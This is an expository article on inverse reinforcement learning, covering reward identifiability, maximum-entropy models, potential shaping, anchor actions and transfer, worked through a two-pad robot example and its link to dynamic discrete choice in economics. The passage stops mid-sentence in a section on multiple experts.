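# Inverse reinforcement learning for imitation: what it costs to compute and whether it finds the true reward

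## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The function is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has such a function for driving a car or clearing a table, although many people can do both. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recordings of someone doing the task, called demonstrations, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. According to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes computed from it were 16 to 24% better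 on the project's measure of route quality.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a very small example, an operator steers a robot between two pads, A and B, with two buttons, stay and move. The buttons always work. Pad B charges the battery, so each step that begins on B earns a reward of 1, and each step that begins on A earns 0. The robot starts on A.

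A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. One policy for the robot is to always press move on A and stay on B. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Here γ = 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half as much. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. Under the policy above, B has value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and A has value 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

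The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

where the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one. For the robot, the first step carries half of all the weight, so the pair (A, move) has occupancy 0.5 and the pair (B, stay) has the other 0.5. The expected discounted reward of a policy is the sum of $d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every possible reward function, including one that nobody knows.

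### Ng and Russell's problem

Control theorists had studied an inverse problem for linear systems since Kalman's work in 1964. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the problem to MDPs, where the task is to find a reward function that makes a given policy optimal when everything else about the process is known. The paper covers the case where the whole policy is known and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

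For a finite set of states and a reward that depends on the state alone, they worked out exactly which rewards qualify. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the condition in this form: if the expert always takes action $a_1$, then for every other action $a$ the vector of rewards $R$ must satisfy

$$(P_{a_1}-P_{a})(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 .$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the list of state values under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. For the robot, $a_1$ means "go to B", whichever button does that. The state values are $2R_B$ on pad B and $R_A + R_B$ on pad A, so the condition reduces to $R_B \ge R_A$.

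The expert's behaviour is optimal under the true reward, 0 on A and 1 on B, but also under rewards of 0 and 1000, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell observed that an all-zero reward makes any behaviour optimal in any MDP, because every policy earns the same. They called this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among them. Their method prefers rewards that make the expert's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. Linear programming can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but the robot's operator may not share the preference for a wide margin.

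More data of the same kind does not rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer run a sequence of experiments in different environments, but a constant reward is consistent with the agent's behavior in all of them. Their definition of success therefore has to allow the algorithm to output anything if the agent really is indifferent.

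### Copying the actions instead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) divides imitation learning into two broad categories, IRL and behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning trains a classifier by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as its label. It can therefore be used to train a robot to behave like its operator without a reward, a model of the environment or reinforcement learning.

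The weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors can compound. A small mistake takes the clone into a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, faced this problem because human drivers stay near the middle of the road, so their recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back to it. Suppose a clone errs with probability 1% at each step of a 100-step task. It would spend an average of one step off course if it recovered at once from each error, but about 37 if it never recovered.

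A reward can help here because a policy trained on it can act well in states that appear in no recording, but only if the reward is correct in those states. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that many rewards agree on everything the expert did but lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited.

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use, and imitation in the same environment requires little accuracy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert's visits the same state-action pairs with the same frequencies and so earns what the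 expert earns. A wrong reward is therefore good enough if training on it produces such a policy.

The other purpose is to train a policy, or predict behaviour, in an environment that has changed. Ng and Russell had this purpose in mind when they described the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Economists nearly always have it in mind too. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes, which had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied. There was no record of how Danes behave under low taxes, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under high taxes, then computed what they would do under other rates.

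The robot example shows how much the two purposes can differ. Suppose somebody rewires the remote control so that the two buttons swap functions. A clone of the operator still presses move on pad A, which now keeps the robot there forever. A policy retrained on the true reward presses stay and reaches the charger. The zero reward explained the original demonstrations perfectly, but retraining on it gives the policy no basis for choosing between the buttons.

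### An expert who sometimes errs

Real operators sometimes make mistakes, but Ng and Russell's condition requires every choice to be optimal. If an operator who usually sends the robot to B sends it to A once by mistake, then A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. Only rewards with $R_A = R_B$ satisfy both requirements, and they are useless because they don't distinguish A from B.

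Most current methods therefore assume a softer kind of optimality, in which the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy. The entropy of the choice in state $s$ is $H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$. It is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely, so the expert gains by spreading its choices. Gleave and Toyer point out that this is useful in practice because every action has some probability, the model treats poor actions as random mistakes, and no set of demonstrations is impossible.

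To find the best policy under this objective, look at one state and suppose that the soft value $Q(s,a)$ of each action is already known. The problem is then to choose probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + H(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero makes each $q_a$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and putting that answer back into the objective gives its maximum, $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Doing the same in every state gives

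$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

The first two equations together are the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the soft-optimal policy. The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum where this one has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Kang proves that applying the equation once to a guess at $Q$ multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution.

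In the robot example, both pads offer the same two destinations, so their soft values differ only by the reward collected at each pad, and $V(B) - V(A) = 1$. From either pad, heading for B is worth 0.5 more than heading for A, which is γ times that difference. The operator therefore goes to B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.622$ from either pad. Substituting the difference into the equation for $V(A)$ gives $V(A) = 0.5\,V(A) + \log(1+e^{0.5})$, so $V(A) = 1.948$ and $V(B) = 2.948$.

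| Pad | Button | Leads to | Soft value Q | Probability | Occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | A | 0.974 | 0.378 | 0.260 |
| A | move | B | 1.474 | 0.622 | 0.429 |
| B | stay | B | 2.474 | 0.622 | 0.194 |
| B | move | A | 1.974 | 0.378 | 0.118 |

The operator expects 1.948 from pad A, of which only 0.622 is reward and 1.326 is entropy bonus. Starting from zero, the first three passes of the soft Bellman equation give 0.693, 1.321 and 1.634 for $V(A)$, and each later pass halves the remaining error.

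Under this model, a zero reward no longer fits every possible behavior. It predicts that the operator picks each button half the time, so a long enough record with one button picked 62% of the time rules it out. The size of the reward now affects behavior too. A reward of 2 on pad B would raise the probability from 0.622 to 0.731. Both results depend on the assumed weight of the entropy bonus, which is 1 here, because an operator with twice the reward and twice the entropy weight would behave identically.

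### The same model in economics

Economists were estimating this model in the 1980s, more than a decade before Ng and Russell, and called it dynamic discrete choice. In each period, every action carries an extra payoff, called a shock, that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent places no value on randomness and takes the action with the highest sum of $Q(s,a)$ and shock. The shocks are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities.

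Kang's proof that the models coincide relies on two properties of the Gumbel distribution. The probability that action $a$ has the highest total is $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all actions, which is the soft-optimal policy. The expected value of the highest total is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ when the shocks average zero, which is the soft value. A different average shifts all the values by the same constant and leaves the choices unchanged. In the robot's case, the operator chooses B when the difference between two Gumbel shocks exceeds −0.5, which again has probability 0.622.

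The vocabularies have stayed apart, and a reader who moves between the two literatures needs a dictionary:

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
| --- | --- |
| reward | flow payoff, or utility |
| policy | conditional choice probabilities |
| softmax | multinomial logit |
| soft value of an action | choice-specific value |
| soft Bellman equation | smoothed Bellman equation |
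| entropy bonus | expected shock of the chosen action |
| behaviour under new dynamics | counterfactual |

The two fields still disagree about the source of the randomness in people's choices. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy, and they prefer to attribute the randomness to factors the observer cannot see. Records of states and actions cannot show which explanation is right, because both assign the same probability to every such record when their scales match. This equivalence is useful for inferring rewards, since a theorem about what the data determine, or a faster estimation method, from either field also applies in the other.

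### Cost and identifiability

Computing the behaviour from the reward took a few lines in the two-pad example. Inferring the reward from the behaviour raises two questions, and Rawat and Rust find researchers in both literatures struggling with them. The first is how much computation it takes. The standard method solves the soft Bellman equation again for every reward it tries, and a realistic problem may have millions of states and need thousands of tries. The second is identifiability, or whether the behaviour determines the reward even for an observer with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, isolated this second question by giving the algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities, which ruled out sampling error. After 2,000 optimisation steps, the algorithm had found a reward whose optimal policy was close to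 the true policy, but the reward itself was wrong.

The question of how much computation is needed can't be separated from whether the method finds the true reward. The reward that takes the least computation is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. It needs no solver, since cloning already supplies the probabilities. For the robot, this reward is −0.474 for heading to B and −0.974 for heading to A, from either pad, and its soft-optimal policy is exactly the operator's. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which leaves every soft-optimal choice unchanged. If the buttons are swapped, however, this reward transfers no better than the clone. A policy trained on it presses the same buttons as before, with the same probabilities, and the robot heads for the wrong pad 62% of the time.

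An assumption that identifies the reward can also reduce the computation needed. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward is built from K known features. One of the economists' estimators then has to solve K + 1 systems of linear equations, each with as many equations as there are states. If the analyst already knows the reward of one action in every state, the estimator needs to solve only one system.

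## Which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Infinitely many rewards fit the robot's demonstrations exactly, and the logarithm of the operator's action probabilities is one of them. All of them differ from the true reward by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. To shape a reward, choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and set

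$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Phi(s')\big].$$

On each step, the bonus adds the potential of the current state and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state. The next step adds back the amount subtracted, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the first state. Suppose Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. A robot that stays on pad A forever gains an extra 2 − (1/2 × 2) = 1 on each step, which is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 in total. A robot that moves to B at once and stays there gains 2 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The total bonus is 2 under both plans, so it doesn't affect which one is better.

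### Shaping and the soft-optimal policy

The proof for a soft-optimal expert takes two lines. Let $Q$ and $V$ solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward $r$, and add the potential to both. Substitution shows that the result solves the equation for $r'$:

$$r'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')+\Phi(s')\big] = r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]+\Phi(s) = Q(s,a)+\Phi(s),$$

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)} = V(s)+\Phi(s).$$

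The equation has only one solution, so these must be the soft values under $r'$. The probability of an action is $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Φ(s) cancels in the exponent, so every action keeps its probability in every state.

The converse also holds: within one environment, nothing except shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting the definition of $Q$ gives

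$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Every reward is thus the logarithm of its soft-optimal policy plus a shaping term built from its value function. If two rewards $r$ and $r'$ have the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves a shaping term with $\Phi = V' - V$.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* goes slightly further and proves that any function of the state can be $V$. For each choice of $V$, exactly one reward has that value function and the observed policy. Demonstrations therefore give no information about the value function, but anyone who learned it from another source could calculate the reward directly. The paper also gives a way to count what the demonstrations leave undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in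 each state add up to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. The robot's reward has four numbers, and the operator's behaviour fixes two combinations of them but leaves the values of the two pads undetermined.

Economists reached the corresponding result for dynamic discrete choice earlier, and Kang treats Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper as the classical source. The result also applies to soft-optimal experts because the two models are equivalent.

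Here are three rewards for the robot that fit the operator equally well:

| Pad | Button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped with Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 0 | log π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | A | 0 | 1 | −0.974 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 2 | −0.474 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 1 | −0.474 |
| B | move | A | 1 | 0 | −0.974 |

Under each of these rewards, a soft-optimal robot heads for B with probability 0.622 from either pad. To check the log π column, suppose both pads have a soft value of zero. Then the soft value of each button is its reward, log π, and the logarithm of the summed exponentials is log(0.622 + 0.378) = log 1 = 0, as supposed. The policy is $e^{\log\pi}$, which is the operator's own. This reward is the true one shaped with Φ = −V, so the potentials are −1.948 on A and −2.948 on B.

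Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a myopic reward, because an agent that has it can ignore the future and still act optimally. They also prove that IRL restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. An algorithm that is allowed any reward function may therefore return one that only encodes the policy behavioural cloning would learn.

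### Larger spaces and unvisited states

The proofs above assume finite lists of states and actions and an observer who knows the expert's policy in every state, but recordings cover only the states the expert visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (May 2026) extend the theorem to general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. They show that changing the reward leaves the distribution of recorded trajectories the same if and only if the change consists of shaping plus an arbitrary change on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

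This extra freedom is small for a soft-optimal expert. Such an expert eventually tries every action, so with finitely many states, the only unvisited ones are those that no sequence of actions can reach, such as a third pad behind a locked door. In a continuous space, any given recording will also almost surely miss a given single point, such as a speed of exactly 30 km/h. All soft-optimal policies in a given environment leave the same state-action pairs unvisited, whatever the reward.

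When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn the theorem into a way to calculate which combinations of weights the demonstrations cannot determine. These are the directions in weight space along which the fitting loss has no curvature. They don't depend on the true weights, so an analyst can find them before knowing those weights.

### An expert who never errs

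A perfect operator, who always heads for B, would be more useful to copy than a soft-optimal operator who heads for A 38% of the time, but less useful for inferring a reward. The soft-optimal operator's probabilities give the exact difference between the soft values of heading for B and heading for A, which is log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5. From the perfect operator, an observer learns only that heading for B has the higher value.

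Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what this leaves open. They consider an expert who uses every optimal action and no others. A reward fits such an expert if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that the expert uses. Here ψ serves as the value function, and as before it can be anything. The difference is that each unused action now supplies an inequality where the soft-optimal expert supplied an equation. For the robot, the rewards for staying on A and for leaving B can take any values below a ceiling. A penalty of 10 for leaving the charger fits a perfect operator, and so does a penalty of 1,000.

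Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal operator also do not reveal the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best action. The choices of a soft-optimal operator do depend on scale. If the reward is R at pad B and 0 at pad A, a soft-optimal operator heads for B with probability $1/(1+e^{-R/2})$, which is 0.622 for R = 1 and 0.993 for R = 10, and approaches 1 as R grows. A perfectly optimal operator heads for B with probability 1 for every positive R. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* contrasts its results with those of Amin and Singh, who observed perfectly optimal experts in several well-chosen environments and could still recover the reward only up to a scale and a constant.

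With a finite record, even a soft-optimal expert may make too few mistakes to reveal R. At R = 10, there is about an even chance that 100 recorded choices contain no mistakes, and such a record looks the same as one from an operator with R = 1,000.

A perfect expert also visits fewer states than a soft-optimal one. Suppose another button would take the robot to a third pad, C. A soft-optimal operator would press it now and then, but a perfect one who prefers B never would. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such unvisited states are almost unconstrained. The only condition is that going there must be unattractive enough that the expert never does, and a large enough penalty on the button that leads to C can offset any reward there.

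Skalse and colleagues find that mistakes are also informative when people compare pairs of trajectories. Noiseless answers reveal only which trajectory is better, but noisy answers can reveal how much better it is. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The observer can convert 0.622 into a difference of 0.5 only by assuming that the operator errs exactly as in the soft-optimal model, with a known weight on entropy.

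### Swapping the buttons

The three rewards in the table lead to different policies when the environment changes. As in the earlier example, the remote control's two buttons are swapped, so that stay now changes pads and move keeps the robot where it is. An engineer then trains a new soft-optimal policy on each reward, with the reward values still assigned to the same pads and buttons.

The true reward depends only on the pad, so B is still worth 1 more than A under the new wiring. Heading to B is still worth 0.5 more than heading to A, so the robot still goes to B with probability 0.622, but it now presses the other button to get there.

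With the log π reward, the soft value of both pads is zero under the old wiring. It stays zero under the new wiring because the exponentials of the rewards add up to one on each pad, wherever the buttons lead. The robot therefore presses each button with the same probability as before, and now heads for A with probability 0.622.

The shaped reward does even worse. In general, the result depends only on the gap between the potentials, δ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). The shaping term rewards each button according to where it used to lead, which gives the button that now leads to A an advantage of 0.5δ over the other. Pad A is also worth δ − 1 more than pad B, which adds 0.5(δ − 1) after discounting. Heading for A is therefore worth δ − 0.5 more than heading for B.

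| Reward used for training | δ | Heads for B, old wiring | Heads for B, new wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| log π | 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Shaped with Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 0 | 2 | 0.622 | 0.182 |

The demonstrations do not constrain δ. We can choose δ so that the reward still fits the operator's demonstrations perfectly but, after the rewiring, sends the robot to the charger with any probability we like between 0 and 1.

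This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, because their rewards may depend on the state in which the agent actually lands. If the reward subtracts the potential of the pad where the robot lands, the shaping terms cancel under any wiring. The rewards in the table subtract the potential of the pad each button led to before the change, so the terms no longer cancel after it.

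Letting the reward depend on the landing does not solve the problem. The operator never pressed stay on A and landed on B, so such a reward can give this event any value without affecting its fit to the recordings. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, which covers any change to such a reward that preserves its average for each state and action under the original dynamics.

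### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with a framework that Skalse and colleagues first proposed two years earlier. They model a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see, such as the soft-optimal policy in a given environment. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same result for both. Unlimited data can show which group contains the true reward, but which member of that group is returned depends on the algorithm.

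The intended use is a function too. Call it g. It might take a reward and return the best policy in the environment where the robot will work. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. In other words, no group may contain two rewards that the use would treat differently.

A better algorithm cannot make up for an unsuitable source of data, because anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. If the table of Q-values is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every policy derived from it and every recording of such a policy. The framework assumes unlimited data and, in its basic form, a correct model of the expert.

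**Imitation in the same environment.** Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert are sufficient for this use. Shaping adds the same constant to the expected return of every policy, so all the rewards in a group rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is not a problem here. The result also applies when a robot optimizes the recovered reward instead of copying the expert. If the engineer keeps the old wiring and trains a robot on the log π reward without an entropy bonus, the robot heads for B every time, as it would with the true reward. It therefore outperforms the operator whose probabilities supplied the reward.

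A perfect expert is a weaker source even for this purpose. All the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies, but they can rank other policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. If the reward for leaving pad B were changed from 1 to −10, a perfect operator would behave as before. A robot that never leaves pad A gets 0 under both rewards, while one that shuttles between the pads gets 0.67 under the true reward and −6.7 under the altered one. This matters because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and the engineer then depends on the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

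**Transfer.** Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations from soft-optimal or perfect experts cannot guarantee a reward that transfers to new dynamics. If rewards may depend on the next state, and the dynamics change for even one state and action, then some rewards in the same group have different optimal policies in the new environment. They also measure the disagreement on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Every group contains pairs of rewards at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it, however small the change in the dynamics.

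A tiny change can have such a large effect because the rewards involved are extreme. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a reward function assigns 1,000 to the first and −1,000 to the second. The average is zero, so demonstrations cannot distinguish this function from one that assigns zero to both. If the probability of the first state rises to 51%, the average becomes 20. The theorem describes the worst case, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return such a function.

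Skalse and Abate acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, because redistribution is then impossible. Transfer can still fail under this restriction. All three rewards for the robot satisfy it, and two still lead the robot away from the charger.

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, and Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem about it. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the original wiring, future rewards get more weight, and the robot trained on the true reward now heads for B with probability 0.711. With log π the probability stays at 0.622, because future rewards don't affect the choice under this myopic reward. With the shaped reward it falls to 0.525.

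The group contains rewards that transfer correctly, including the true one. Identifying them requires information from outside these demonstrations, such as the known reward of one action or the behaviour of a second expert in different conditions.

Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind using the reward to learn what the expert wants. Understanding a person, rather than just imitating them, requires knowing their actual intentions. By the test above, a claim about what the expert wants is safe only if it holds for every reward in the group.

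Very few claims about the pads hold under all of these rewards. "The operator likes being on B" is true of the true reward, but under the shaped reward every step on A earns at least 1 and every step on B earns at most 1. Under log π every step is a loss, and the smallest loss on either pad comes from pressing a particular button. The claim that does hold is that, with this wiring and discount factor, heading for B is worth 0.5 more to the operator than heading for A. That number combines what the operator gets now with what the operator expects later, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* describes separating the two as the basic difficulty of IRL.

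A real person could have one of the alternative rewards. A second operator, for example, might have the shaped reward, and so enjoy being on pad A and enjoy leaving it even more. This operator would press the same buttons as the first with the same probabilities, however long anyone watched. Once both had learned the new wiring, the first would take the robot to the charger 62% of the time and the second 18%.

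## Assumptions and extra data that single out one reward

An observer who knew what one button earns on each pad could tell these two operators apart. Economists often know the reward of one action in advance, and such an action is called an anchor action. In Kang's example, a bus company must decide when to replace its engines. The analyst takes the price of a new engine as given and infers the other rewards from the company's choices.

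### The anchor action

Suppose the anchor action in each state has zero reward. Magnac and Thesmar proved that the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine the whole reward, and Kang also gives a proof.

The first step uses ratios of probabilities. In the soft-optimal model, $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_s).$$

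The policy therefore shows how much better or worse each action is than the anchor, but not what the anchor itself is worth.

The second step finds the value of each state. The anchor earns nothing now, so its soft value is just the discounted value of the state it leads to. That soft value also equals $V(s)+\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$, which gives

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

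Each state has one such equation, and all are linear. They describe an agent that always takes the anchor action and collects $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ on each step. Because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

The third step puts these values into the soft Bellman equation, which gives $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. If the anchor's reward is known but not zero, the argument still works with that reward added to the right-hand side of the equation for $V$.

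Now suppose that someone watching the robot believes that pressing move always earns 0. This is true on pad A but false on pad B, where every step earns 1. The second step gives

$$V(A)=0.474+0.5\,V(B),\qquad V(B)=0.974+0.5\,V(A),$$

so $V(A)=1.281$ and $V(B)=1.615$. The third step then gives a reward of −1/3 for staying on A and +1/3 for staying on B. This is not the true reward, but it reproduces the operator exactly. From either pad, heading for B earns 1/3 more at once, and B is worth 1/3 more than A, which adds 1/6 after discounting. The total is the same 0.5 as before.

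Recordings cannot show that the anchor is wrong, because the three steps return a reward for any choice of anchor and any policy that gives every action some probability. They return one even for a person who does not follow the soft-optimal model, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that it need not be that person's actual reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since every soft-optimal policy has some reward under which the anchor earns zero. Such a reward is enough for imitation, but a wrong anchor does harm once the environment changes.

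Recent papers have loosened the assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the observer know the average reward (possibly zero) in each state under some known policy. If that policy always takes the same action in each state, the assumption reduces to an ordinary anchor. If it picks all actions equally often and the average is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that knowing such an average determines the reward, because averaging the soft Bellman equation over the known policy again leaves one linear equation for each state.

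The table below applies four such assumptions to the same operator. The last column gives the probability that a robot trained on the resulting reward heads for B after someone swaps the buttons.

| Assumption | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Heads for B after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move earns 0 on A and 1 on B (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| Move earns 0 on both pads | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.458 |
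| The two buttons average 0 on each pad | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0.378 |
| Stay earns 0 on both pads | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.182 |

Here, assuming that the buttons average zero gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the operator's action probabilities plus a constant. The resulting robot transfers no better than a clone, even though this assumption looks the most neutral of the four. An analyst who plans to use a reward in a new environment therefore needs an assumption that is true, not just convenient.

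### Rewards that depend only on the state

Someone who knows no reward in advance may still assume that the operator cares only about which pad the robot is on. By the shaping theorem, two rewards $r$ and $r'$ that fit the same soft-optimal expert differ by $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$. If neither reward depends on the action, neither does their difference. If each action also always leads to the same next state from $s$, then $\Phi$ must be equal at all the states that can follow $s$.

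This gives a condition that one can check from the environment's possible transitions. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of links join all the states, the environment is decomposable, a term that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced with their adversarial method of IRL. Kang's separation lemma shows why this condition determines the reward up to an added constant. Suppose that two functions satisfy $u(s)+v(s')=0$ for every possible transition from $s$ to $s'$. If $s$ can lead to $x$ or to $y$, then $v(x)=v(y)=-u(s)$. Linked states therefore have the same value of $v$. Since chains of links join all the states, $v$ is constant, and so is $u$. Setting $u=r'-r-\Phi$ and $v=\gamma\Phi$ shows that $\Phi$ is some constant $c$ and that $r'=r+(1-\gamma)c$. The added constant never affects behaviour.

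The robot can go from pad A to either pad, so A and B share a predecessor and the condition holds. The operator's 0.622 means that γ times the difference in value between the pads is 0.5, so the difference is 1. Heading for B has the same probability from both pads and leads to the same place, so the rewards of the two pads must also differ by 1, which gives the true reward up to a constant.

The condition fails if the state includes something like a clock. Suppose the robot alternates between day and night shifts at every step. Day states then lead only to night states and vice versa, so no day state shares a predecessor with a night state. An operator who enjoys working at night would behave exactly like one who does not, because no action can change when night comes.

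Random transitions require a stronger condition. In an example with three pads, A, B and C, and two buttons, one button always leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. All three pads share a predecessor, but a function Φ that is 0 on A, 1 on B and 2 on C has an expected value of 1 after either button. With γ = 0.5, the observer could therefore subtract 0.5 from the reward of A, add 0.5 to that of B and add 1.5 to that of C without changing any choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that such a change is impossible when each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Adding a third button that always leads to A would meet this condition. The exact requirement is that only constant functions have an expected next value that, in each state, is the same for every action.

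Unlike an anchor, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state can be refuted by recordings. With n states and k actions, a state-only reward leaves only the n numbers of the value function to explain the relative probabilities of the k actions in each state. On the two pads, a state-only reward implies that the operator heads for B equally often from both. An operator who did so 62% of the time from A and 75% from B could not have such a reward. For such cases, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* suggests using least squares to find the value function that makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

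An operator can pass the test and still violate the assumption. The operator who likes pad A heads for B equally often from both pads, but has a reward that depends on the button, since leaving A earns more than staying there. The method would return rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and would wrongly predict that this operator still reaches B 62% of the time after the rewiring.

### Several experts with the same reward

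An observer who prefers not to assume anything about the form of the reward can collect more data instead. Suppose that two experts have the same reward but different discount factors or work in different environments. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree:

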